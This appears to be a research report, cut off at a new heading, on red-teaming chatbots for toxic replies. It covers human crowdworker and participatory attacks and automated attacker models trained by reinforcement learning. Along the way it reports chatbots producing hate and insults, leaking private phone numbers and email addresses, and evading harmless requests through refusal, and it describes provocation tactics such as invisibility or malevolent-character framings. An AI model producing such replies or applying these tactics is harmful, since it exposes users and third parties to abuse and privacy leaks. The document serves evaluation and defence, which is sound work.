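# Worst-case red-teaming of chatbots before release: finding toxic failures and building defences from them

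## What is worst-case red-teaming, and what counts as a toxic failure?

Red-teaming a chatbot means deliberately probing it for harmful behaviour so that its developers can fix what they find. AI developers borrowed the term from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates a realistic attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Worst-case red-teaming looks for the most harmful reply a chatbot gives over many inputs and many tries, rather than its usual one. For toxic text (hate, abuse, harassment, sexual or self-harm content), researchers often cite the early case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016.

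Microsoft intended Tay to learn language from the people who chatted with it. Fortune (2016) reported that within 24 hours, pranksters, many of them users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had started offensive conversations with Tay, and it was posting racist and sexist tweets of its own. It had over 50,000 followers by then, according to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Microsoft shut it down. Peter Lee of Microsoft then wrote that the company had "prepared for many types of abuses of the system" but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not explain the oversight. PCWorld reported a common guess, which Microsoft did not confirm, that users asked Tay to repeat phrases and it both repeated and learned them.

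Microsoft had thought about abuse before the release, quite a lot by Lee's account, but it had not run the one test that mattered.

Developers of most later chatbots train the model first and then release a fixed version that does not learn from the public. This rules out the cause that people suspected in Tay's case, but it doesn't remove toxic text from the training data. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, point out that models trained on large internet datasets reproduce derogatory associations in the data and can amplify them. A chatbot can therefore be capable of toxic replies on the day of its release, and whether a given user sees one is partly a matter of chance.

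### Why the same question can get a harmless reply and a toxic one

A chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In a process called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the reply is complete. An unlikely word drawn early strongly affects the rest of the reply because every later token depends on the words before it, so after a reply begins with an insult, more insults become likely.

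A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The model gives each candidate token a score $s_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Take only two candidates, a polite word with score 5 and a rude one with score 1. At $T=1$ the rude word comes up about once in 56 draws. At $T=0.7$ it comes up about once in 300. At $T=0$ the software simply takes the highest score every time, so in principle the rude word never appears. Real systems choose among many thousands of tokens at every step, but the principle is the same. The random draws themselves depend on a starting number, the seed, and a new seed can give a new reply to an identical question.

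Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between tries. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds. A second language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18 to 28 per cent of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1 per cent of requests got differing labels at temperature 0 and 23.6 per cent at temperature 1. The few changes at temperature 0 come from small rounding differences in the hardware and from the judging model's inconsistency. A single try on Llama at temperature 1 matched the verdict from many tries 90.3 per cent of the time.

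Larsen's figures measure changes in refusal, not rates of toxic text, and a move from refusing to half-answering counts as a change. The instability was mostly in requests for copyrighted material, where it is unclear whether complying does any harm; the 15 requests about self-harm got nearly the same verdict every time. Still, the mechanism is general, and testers plan for it. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers attack Anthropic's models and showed the workers two sampled replies at every turn, partly to give them twice as many chances to catch a bad one.

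An input's elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled reply to it is harmful. If that probability is 1 per cent, a tester who tries the input once will almost certainly see nothing wrong, and the average reply will look fine. Over 100 tries, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 per cent ($1-0.99^{100}$), and if a million users each send the input once, they will receive about 10,000 harmful replies. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google language model, points out that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for an application.

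Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, showed that checking a single reply can miss toxic output. They took sentence openings from web pages and had five language models continue each one 25 times. Even when the opening was not toxic, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic ranged from 44 to 60 per cent. These models were raw text predictors, not trained to behave well in conversation, so the rates are a poor guide to how a current chatbot behaves. Developers still have reason to look at the worst of many replies as well as the average, because the average describes what most users get but the worst reply is the one that hurts somebody. Estimating the worst reply from a test far smaller than the deployment is a statistical problem in its own right.

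### What testers count as toxic

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free tool that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw built to moderate comment sections. It treats a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, and it has separate scores for threats, insults, identity attacks, profanity and severe toxicity. The tool's engineering manager said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used it to help evaluate their models' output. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the tool's last day of service.

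Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, warn against treating toxicity and hate speech as the same thing. Toxicity covers rude language in general, while hate speech targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. A chatbot that calls its user an idiot has produced a toxic reply but not hate speech.

Developers who test chatbots tend to work from a list of harm categories. One common list comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, and several of its categories concern toxic text. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), adapting the MLCommons wording, defines *hate* as content that dehumanises or demeans people, or promotes harm against them, because of a protected characteristic. The sexual categories include harassment, sexual extortion and the abuse of children. *Suicide and self-harm*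 covers replies that enable, encourage or endorse deliberate self-injury. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) does not count replies that state facts about suicide, or replies about fad diets, as violations.

The two approaches can give different results for the same reply. A polite message that encourages someone to starve herself could well pass a test for rudeness, yet it plainly falls under self-harm. In this report, a toxic reply is one that is hateful, abusive, harassing or sexually inappropriate, or that encourages harm, by a criterion the tester has to state. Some testers don't state one. For example, Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined because people disagree about what is harmful, and had their crowdworkers choose the worse of two replies.

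Even with a clear criterion, whether a reply is a toxic failure depends on who reads it and what was said before it, as well as on its words. Dinan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that read out a news story and announced, "Santa Claus is definitely dead." This is a mildly funny headline to an adult but inappropriate for a six-year-old. Similarly, "I agree with you!" is harmless in most conversations but not in answer to a hateful statement. Dinan and colleagues call this failure the yea-sayer or ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot that echoed its users, and distinguish it from the "Tay effect", in which the system produces the harmful content itself. Perspective API scores a short text on its own, so it gives "I agree with you!" the same score whatever statement it answers. Perez and colleagues found such classifiers inaccurate on chatbot replies for this reason, and trained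 one that also reads the earlier turns.

The user's intent matters too. Some users set out to provoke a chatbot, as Tay's did, while others ask an ordinary question and get a vile reply. Microsoft's red team judges the accidental case "probably worse", even when the text is identical, and complains that most research assumes an attacker (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). That seems right for the person who reads the reply. For example, the team's testers played distressed users who had lost a loved one or spoke of harming themselves, and watched how the chatbot answered. Such a user has not asked for a harmful reply and may be too distressed to shrug it off.

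Provoked failures also do harm, however. When pranksters provoked Tay into posting toxic messages, its followers saw them too. A developer therefore has to test with the plain, natural questions ordinary users ask and with the persistent, inventive pressure applied by people trying to provoke a failure.

### From a toxic reply to a fix

Ganguli and colleagues define red-teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating it to avoid them. The work repeats in a cycle, roughly as follows.

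1. Choose the harms to look for and write down a criterion for each.
2. Write or generate test cases. A test case is one input, or one whole conversation.
3. Run them on the chatbot under test, the target model, and collect several replies to each.
4. Judge the replies. The evaluator may be a person, a classifier or another language model.
5. Group the failures, so that hundreds of flagged replies become a short list of faults.
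6. Build a fix, such as a filter that blocks harmful replies or new examples to train on.
7. Test the fix on cases that nobody used to build it (a held-out test), and on harmless requests as well.
8. Decide whether to release.

In an invented example, the testers' list of harms includes insults to groups. They write 200 requests for jokes, send each one 20 times and collect 4,000 replies, of which the evaluator flags 60. The testers read these and find that 48 make the same joke about islanders being stupid, so they record those 48 as one fault. The developers find a batch of old islander jokes in the training data and remove it for the next version. For the current version, they add training examples in which the chatbot tells a good-natured joke. They then try 50 new joke requests. If the chatbot now insults mainlanders instead, or has stopped telling jokes altogether, they go back a few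 steps. If neither has happened, somebody still has to decide whether the 12 unexplained failures are rare and mild enough to accept.

Perez and colleagues found a real case like the islander jokes when they tested a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model, which recited a joke about dyslexic people. They traced the joke to the training data, which contained it 546 times. Developers can remove text like that before they train the next model. Most failures are harder to explain. Bullwinkel and colleagues remark that a tester who has found a harmful reply often doesn't know why it appeared or which other inputs would produce something similar.

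Step 7 includes harmless requests because a model could otherwise pass by refusing to help. The models that Ganguli and colleagues found hardest to attack tended to be harmless because they were evasive.

In practice, developers repeat the cycle of testing and fixing. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from an industry body of large AI developers, describes how Microsoft tested Bing Chat, its first product built on OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 20 specialists first probed the raw model, without any of Microsoft's own protections, to see what it could do. More than 50 then tested the chatbot in weekly rounds with protections in place, and passed what they found to the teams that measured and fixed problems. Testers were still finding new kinds of risk in this second phase, although they had started from a list of known ones. A fix can also introduce a fault of its own,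 which Bullwinkel and colleagues give as a reason to keep attacking after each repair.

### How red-teaming differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. One example is AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark for chatbots. Its first version, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 categories of hazard, including hate, sexual content, and suicide and self-harm. It has a hidden set of prompts and a practice set. Each conversation consists of one prompt and one reply, and specialised language models judge whether the reply breaks the rules. The chatbot receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

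A benchmark gives every chatbot the same kind of test, so a buyer can compare two products, and a developer can check whether this month's version is worse than last month's. Red-teaming is bad at such comparisons, because two teams with different testers and ideas will get different results from the same chatbot, and a low count of failures may only mean that the testers were unimaginative. But red-teaming can find failures that nobody had listed in advance. *STAR* (2024) calls it an adaptive method, in which testers choose each attempt based on what the chatbot has just done. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) compares a benchmark to the routine tests that programmers run after every change, and red-teaming to the discovery of new bugs, for which they then write new tests.

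Fixed tests and human red-teaming can lead to opposite conclusions about the same safeguard. Anthropic's researchers had found on fixed tests that placing sample dialogues of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before each conversation made their models markedly less toxic. But when Ganguli and colleagues had people attack models with this protection, the models were not significantly harder to break than those without it. The fixed-test results were accurate for the questions in those tests, but people trying to get a bad reply also ask other questions.

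Neither method can show that a chatbot is safe. Ghosh and colleagues write that no evaluation can guarantee safety, and Dinan and colleagues say their own test suite can reveal particular errors but cannot prove there are none.

Automation has also blurred the line between red-teaming and benchmarking, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes. A program that generates 10,000 test cases once and replays them on every new model is running a benchmark, even if it is called red-teaming. Some teams also deliberately use red-teaming results to build measurement tests. At Microsoft, the examples that testers found by hand in Bing Chat became the seeds of much larger test sets, which other teams used to measure how common each problem was.

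## How do human testers draw out a chatbot's worst replies?

Human testers find most bad replies by talking to the chatbot, watching how it responds and probing apparent weaknesses. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic set a pattern for doing this with a large group, and researchers were still reusing their instructions in 2026. Ganguli's team hired 324 US crowdworkers (people who take small paid tasks online), who made 38,961 attacks on the company's models, each a single conversation on one topic. The earlier Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which crowdworkers produced in much the same way, has about 5,000 conversations.

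Anthropic told workers to "make the AI behave badly". It suggested some topics and asked for creativity rather than obvious profanity, but otherwise let them choose their own approach. Before starting, a worker wrote a short note on what they planned to try. They then typed a message, saw two replies from the same model, and picked the more harmful one. After about four such turns, the worker rated the whole attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful) and moved on to a new topic. Anthropic assigned the models at random and did not tell workers which one they were talking to. Most ratings were at either end of the scale, and workers considered about 35 per cent of their attacks successful.

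### How picking the worse reply trains a preference model

The choice between two replies also produces training data. Each time a worker picks the more harmful reply, Anthropic gets a pair of replies to the same message, with the worse one labelled. A four-turn conversation gives four labelled pairs, even if the attack fails, because the worker still has to choose between two mild replies.

Developers use such pairs to train a preference model, which reads a conversation and gives the latest reply a score. In Anthropic's version a higher score means less harmful. The usual training method assumes that the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one reply to the other:

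$$P(A \text{ is less harmful than } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A scores 2 points higher, it is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the preference model until it gives high probability to the choices that the workers actually made.

This method doesn't require anyone to define harm or score individual replies, which suited Anthropic because it had left "harmful" undefined. But the preference model learns whatever mixture of opinions the workers held. Ganguli and colleagues also trained it on separate comparisons of how helpful replies were, because a chatbot can score well on harmlessness by refusing everything.

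They needed many pairs for this, so they aimed nearly half of all the attacks (17,739) at one model version with 52 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count roughly indicates its size.

### Which models were hardest to break

The researchers compared four types of model, each in three sizes: 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| Model type | How it works | How hard it was to attack |
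|---|---|---|
| Plain | One sample dialogue shows the model how a chat looks | Easy at all three sizes |
| Prompted | Fourteen sample dialogues show a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No harder than the plain model |
| Best of 16 | The prompted model drafts 16 replies and the preference model picks the least harmful | Hardest overall, with no clear effect of size |
| Trained with human feedback | Training rewards the model for replies that the preference model scores highly | Harder as the model grew, by the preference model's scores |

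The researchers measured success in two ways. Workers gave their own ratings from 0 to 4, and the preference model scored every reply in a conversation. The researchers kept the lowest of the model's scores to measure the worst case, so a conversation with five pleasant replies and one vile one got the vile one's score.

Workers found the best-of-16 models the hardest to break, and the preference model's scores support this. By those scores, models trained with human feedback became steadily harder to attack as they grew, matching best-of-16 at 52 billion parameters, but the workers' ratings show no clear trend with size for any type of model. As Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge, Anthropic had trained the human-feedback models to get high scores from this same preference model, so their good results on that measure partly reflect the training. The larger models may still have been safer,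 even if the workers did not clearly notice a difference.

Simple probability helps explain why picking from 16 drafts works so well. Suppose that half of the drafts are harmful and that the preference model never makes a mistake. Anthropic showed workers the two least harmful drafts, so a worker would see a harmful one only if at least 15 of the 16 were harmful. If the drafts were independent, that would happen about once in 3,900 turns. Real failures were more common. On some inputs nearly every draft can be bad, and a preference model does make mistakes. The method also has two drawbacks. The developer pays for 16 replies to deliver one, whereas training with human feedback is expensive once and cheap afterwards. The safest-looking draft is also often evasive.

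None of the four model types was safe in the worst case. The two stronger methods had better average scores but still produced many harmful replies. In one example, the best-of-16 model answered a harmful question and began to object only when the conversation got worse.

The ratings are also rather unreliable. The researchers had three other people read each of 1,000 transcripts and judge how successful the attacker had been. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the attackers and reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

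### Who was doing the attacking

About 50 of the 324 workers produced about 80 per cent of the attacks, an average of over 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. The nearly 39,000 attacks in the dataset therefore contain far fewer separate ideas. Some workers padded their output by writing one question that asked for an insult, then sending it repeatedly with a different group or first letter filled in. Anthropic paid most workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they earned more by working quickly.

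Ganguli and colleagues adjusted their comparison of models for differences in skill between workers, and the main findings held. The ranking of the models is therefore probably sound, but no adjustment can add the attacks that a different group of people would have thought of.

Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. None was under 25. About two thirds had a college degree, compared with about one third of the US population. The narrow mix matters especially for toxic text, because hate speech often targets minorities who were barely represented among these workers. Anthropic collected the survey anonymously, so it could not check whether people from different groups had found different failures.

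The workers' attacks had gaps. In the 1,000 reviewed transcripts, discrimination and hate speech were among the most common topics, while self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the rarer ones. Anthropic had told workers to stay within their own tolerance and avoid subjects that upset them, which was considerate but presumably meant that the most upsetting subjects were tested less thoroughly. Anthropic's own researchers, trying the models informally, found that one trained with human feedback would write offensive text when they asked it to play a malevolent character. The workers' attacks included none of this kind. The researchers also doubted whether workers could always recognise a successful attack, since judging an answer about weapons or drugs takes knowledge that they may not have had.

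### Recruiting the people a chatbot might insult

One response to these gaps is to recruit testers from the groups that toxic replies target, which researchers call participatory red-teaming. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, tried it with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on such universities and call them *jibangdae*, a derogatory word. Graduates can face this prejudice when they apply for jobs or even look for someone to marry.

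After a 20-minute lesson, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express the stereotype. They could adapt templates if they wanted. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Attempts averaged 6.7 turns, and the longest took 26.

The participants drew on their own experiences. One, who worked as a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities and built a scenario around such a parent. Others asked a follow-up question when they noticed that a reply gave them the same uneasy feeling as a real encounter.

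They also objected to replies that contained no insult. The fault they marked most often, 35 times, was assuming that regional universities were inferior. Another 27 replies described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it, and some advised graduates to overcome it through their own efforts. A tester who had never faced the prejudice, or a classifier that looks for rude language, could easily pass such advice as harmless.

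That is a reasonable case for recruiting insiders, but Kim and colleagues did not have outsiders attack the same chatbots for comparison, so they did not test whether insiders provoke harmful replies more often. They cite earlier research in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversation as more harmful than other people did, which supports using insiders to judge replies. The insiders' success rate of 63 per cent does not show that they were better attackers than Anthropic's workers, who had different models and a different task.

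Few of the people who build red-teaming datasets work this way. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or reuse such datasets. All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming. Nineteen tested only single messages, although the failures that Kim's participants found often took several turns. The interviewers noticed that practitioners often did not address who might be harmed. Most also had no particular criteria for choosing who judged replies.

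One interviewee described building a dataset about stigmas. The team collected examples by asking people and reading papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. That step would probably have removed the prejudice against Korean regional universities. Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about public datasets than about what large developers do privately. But other people reuse public datasets, so the choices made in building them affect later work too.

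### What the work does to testers

Kim and colleagues gave their participants psychological questionnaires before and after the 45 minutes. Distress rose by an average of 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes, a large effect. Participants also reported more negative feelings, expected more prejudice from others, and thought less of their group's standing. Their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

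Part of the trouble was that some participants took the chatbot's insults as what society privately thinks of them, because it had learned from huge amounts of human writing. One said it felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me". A participant whose attacks all failed was hurt too, and felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the chatbot call people like them inferior.

Still, 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and most were willing to do it again. They were proud of their successes and thought they were protecting other people. Some said they felt both hurt and proud.

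Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much happier experience, with workers who enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. However, the detailed survey they published covers the reviewers, who read other people's attacks, whereas Kim's participants had to provoke insults against themselves. Fifteen reviewers returned 49 responses, which averaged 0.31 out of 4 for feeling upset. The reviewers could skip anything they disliked, were paid by the hour and had a shared chat channel with the researchers.

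Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) center their argument in *When Testing AI Tests Us* on the difference between reading abuse and provoking it. A content moderator looks at harmful material that somebody else made, while a red-teamer has to think like the person who wants it, and may spend hours imitating a white supremacist to see whether the chatbot will join in. They point to earlier interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. They also cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. The participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she was not real. These signs were weaker but still present when she communicated only by text.

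This makes lasting harm plausible, but an employer can't use it to estimate how many testers would suffer it. Shocking a virtual character differs from typing at a chatbot, and Kim and colleagues did not follow their participants long enough to see whether the distress faded. They also had no comparison group, so they could not separate the effect of attacking one's own identity from the effect of seeing harmful text in general.

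Researchers have taken reasonable precautions to protect testers. Kim and colleagues screened 117 prospective participants for trauma symptoms and excluded seven as a result. They promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress during the session, and afterwards participants had a break with a breathing exercise, a debriefing and an offer of free counselling. Anthropic encouraged its workers to take breaks and to alternate the attacks with less unpleasant tasks.

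Kim and colleagues suggest two further changes. Testers should learn beforehand that a chatbot can sound authoritative and be wrong, so that they are less likely to believe its insults. Organisers should also count a good reply as a finding, so that a tester who fails to break the chatbot has still achieved something. Developers could use these good replies too, because participants complained that the chatbots expressed prejudice in many ways but objected to it in only a few stock ways. The researchers did not test the precautions separately, so the study does not show which ones help.

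Crowdworkers have the least protection, since they often work alone and have no employer to provide counselling. Their main safeguard is a warning before they accept the task. Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, held design sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three representatives of the platforms that connect them. The workers wanted clear, specific warnings so they could decide for themselves. Some task designers feared that specific warnings would put people off. The platforms wanted to protect workers without intervening much or losing participants.

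The designers' fear is realistic, but a warning should put off people the task could harm. Someone with a history of self-harm who accepts a vaguely labelled task will discover its content halfway through, which is worse for the worker and probably for the data. Qian and colleagues explored filters that would let workers exclude certain kinds of content, such as harassment, and still see other tasks. The filters would also help with recruitment, because a worker who can't bear one subject may be willing to test another.

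### How instructions change what testers find

The organisers also have to tell testers what to look for, and their instructions vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 were automated. It identified thirteen ways in which the instructions and the surrounding exercise differ. Some instructions are a single line and others run to several hundred words. Some cover one narrow risk, while others, like Anthropic's, cover any bad behaviour. They also differ in whether they include examples and whether they define harm. The exercises differ in the testers' expertise, their pay and the time they get, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two teams that both report testing a chatbot for hate speech may therefore have asked their testers to do quite different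 things.

To see how much this matters, Feffer and colleagues ran a large simulation with language models as the attackers instead of people. They started from five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers, including Anthropic's from 2022 and the ones Kim and colleagues used. They had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) and at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each version, a program refined them, and the researchers aimed them at five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Discarding those with faulty responses left 20,812. Another language model scored each reply out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

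| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad risk / narrower risk / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

Instructions that included examples were associated with more successful attacks, and instructions that defined harm with fewer. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition draws a boundary that may trigger refusals.

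These two results are weaker than the number of attacks makes them look. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions. They were therefore comparing a few organisations' instructions, which also differ in many other ways. The effect of definitions was also only just statistically significant ($p = 0.042$). The researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the simulation with a stronger model, once as attacker and once as target, but the repeats do not separate the effects of examples and definitions from those other differences.

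A proper experiment tested the effect of the instructions' level of detail, which depended on the kind of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6 to 12.5 per cent as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, the closest of the three kinds to toxic text, it was 20.7 per cent with the broad instructions, 16.0 with the middle version and 22.7 with the most specific.

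Feffer and colleagues also estimated that the kind of harm testers were asked to look for affected their success nearly as much as which chatbot they attacked. Changing the harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the chatbot shifted them by about 1.31. When a developer publishes a low success rate, readers therefore need the testers' instructions to interpret it.

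It is not known whether people would respond to instructions in the same way, and Feffer and colleagues say that their simulation is no substitute for studying people. The effect of examples seems likely to carry over, since Kim's participants said that examples of successful attacks on their own stereotype would have helped them more than the general templates they received. The effect of definitions seems less likely to carry over, because a language model with safety training may become cautious when it reads a description of harm, and a crowdworker would not. Human testers also need the definition to decide whether a reply was harmful. Anthropic's workers and reviewers had none, and they often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

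## How do developers automate the search for toxic replies?

At DeepMind in 2022, Perez and colleagues used one language model to write 500,000 test questions and another to check the replies for toxicity. By comparison, Anthropic needed 324 people to make about 39,000 attacks by hand. Most later work on automated red-teaming builds on the DeepMind method.

In each round of the search, an attacker model writes a question, $x$, and the target model gives a reply, $y$. A classifier reads both and estimates the probability, $r(x,y)$, that the reply is offensive. The program saves the questions that drew offensive replies.

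The target was the Gopher chatbot, a language model with 280 billion parameters and a written introduction showing it how to converse. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different introduction. An advantage of using the same model for both is that a model that has memorised something it shouldn't repeat may also be able to generate questions about it. In one case the attacker generated a question asking for the email address of a particular publication, and the chatbot gave the address. For the classifier, the team trained a much smaller version of Gopher on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which people had written.

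Perez and colleagues wanted questions that a person might really ask. Earlier programs had also found inputs that produced offensive text, but many of them were close to gibberish. Ordinary users would never type such inputs, and developers learn little from them about what is wrong with the chatbot.

### Four ways to write the questions

In the simplest method, plain sampling, the researchers gave Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue, repeating this until they had 500,000 different questions. They did not mention offence in the instruction, and only about 2 per cent of the questions were themselves offensive. The chatbot still gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the 500,000 questions, or 3.7 per cent. This is worrying for developers because people use these sorts of questions to make small talk.

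The second method puts earlier questions into the list as examples. The program picks five at a time, with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the score of the reply the question drew and $T$ is 0.1. A question that scored 0.9 is about 55 times as likely to appear as one that scored 0.5. The attacker model doesn't change, but it tends to continue a list in the style of the first entries. This method drew more offensive replies than plain sampling, and the questions stayed about as varied.

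For supervised training, the researchers took the questions that had drawn offensive replies and adjusted the attacker model's parameters to make it more likely to generate similar ones. They trained on each question only once so that the model would not memorise them. The trained attacker drew offensive replies about as often as the method with examples did, but its questions were less varied.

The last method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Here the reward comes from the classifier, and training looks for the attacker $p_r$ that makes the expected score as high as possible:

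$$\max_{p_r}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r,\ y \sim p_t(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

where $p_t$ is the target. In practice, the researchers used $-\log(1-r)$ as the reward. A reply that the classifier thinks 50 per cent likely to be offensive earns 0.7, and one at 99 per cent earns 4.6, so the attacker gains a lot by turning a doubtful failure into a blatant one. Text without a question mark earned −3.

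An attacker that only pursued this reward would eventually write its single best question over and over. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the model they had started with, $p_0$, which was the attacker from supervised training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(p_r \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_w p_r(w)\,\log\frac{p_r(w)}{p_0(w)}$$

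The sum runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose the starting model would choose a certain token once in 1,000 times and the trained attacker chooses it half the time. That token alone adds $0.5 \times \log 500$, or about 3.1, to the penalty. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts against the reward, and the researchers tried 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4.

### One weakness, found hundreds of times

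With the weakest penalty, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40 per cent of the time, over ten times the rate of plain sampling. But 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had discovered that the chatbot behaved badly when someone asked what it would do if nobody could see it. (It liked the idea of spying on people.)

For every 1,000 questions, plain sampling produces about 37 offensive replies on a wide range of subjects. Reinforcement learning produces more than 400, but about 780 of its 1,000 questions involve invisibility. If a developer fixed that one fault, the measured failure rate could fall sharply, but ordinary users would hardly notice a difference because they rarely ask about invisibility.

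The trade-off between success rate and variety affects every method in the rest of this section. A high success rate is useful for imitating a determined attacker or checking whether a repair works, but finding unknown faults requires variety. Perez and colleagues measured variety with Self-BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a question shares with other questions, so a lower score means more variety. No method was best at both success rate and variety. With the strongest penalty, reinforcement learning produced questions about as difficult and varied as those people had written for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset.

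The people and the program found different things, however. Thirty-six per cent of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 per cent for any automated method. The researchers also listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that most often went with offence, and 37 of them appeared nowhere in the human dataset. This shows that an old set of human attacks leaves a lot out. The people who wrote that dataset had no access to this chatbot, though, and human testers who did might have found those failures.

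Plain sampling produced too many failures to read one by one, so the researchers had a program sort the questions into 100 groups by the meaning of their words. Some groups revealed clear faults in the chatbot. It went along with questions that assumed it wanted to do something wrong, such as what it would steal if it could get away with it, and it often became vulgar when asked about embarrassing moments.

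### Looking for other harms with the same loop

To look for a different harm, a developer changes the attacker's instruction and the evaluator. Perez and colleagues found that a new one-sentence instruction usually took only a few minutes to get right. The evaluator can be a text search instead of a language model. To find leaked training data, the researchers searched the 500,000 replies for any run of 13 words that also appeared in the training text, and found one in 1,709 replies. An outsider could not easily have run this check because it requires the training data.

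The researchers then generated 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers and used a pattern-matching program to check the replies, 3,206 of which contained a number. Some were real numbers that belonged to private people or hospitals, and the chatbot presented one hospital's number as its own. It also gave out suicide helplines in the wrong context, which could take helpline workers' time away from people in danger. A similar search for email addresses found 749 that appeared word for word in the training data. The classifier for offensive replies would not be expected to flag any of these failures, because the text isn't toxic.

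To look for prejudice, the attacker wrote the names of about 10,000 groups of people and 100,000 question templates with a gap for the name. The researchers could then ask the same questions about every group and compare how often the replies were offensive. The chatbot was most offensive about majority groups such as white men, which few testers would have thought to check. The researchers blamed its written introduction, which seemed to make it favour certain minorities. The attacker's list also included gnomes and people who like brunch, so a person still had to go through the results.

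Finally, the researchers had the attacker and the chatbot hold conversations of up to 16 turns, 4,000 for each of four methods. When the attacker's messages were meant to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. A reply was also more likely to be offensive when more of the earlier replies had been. This may be partly because some conversations started on nastier subjects, but one offensive reply plausibly also helps to cause the next, just as an early insult makes more insults likely within a reply. Perez and colleagues concluded that developers should end offensive conversations as early as possible.

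### Paying the attacker for something new

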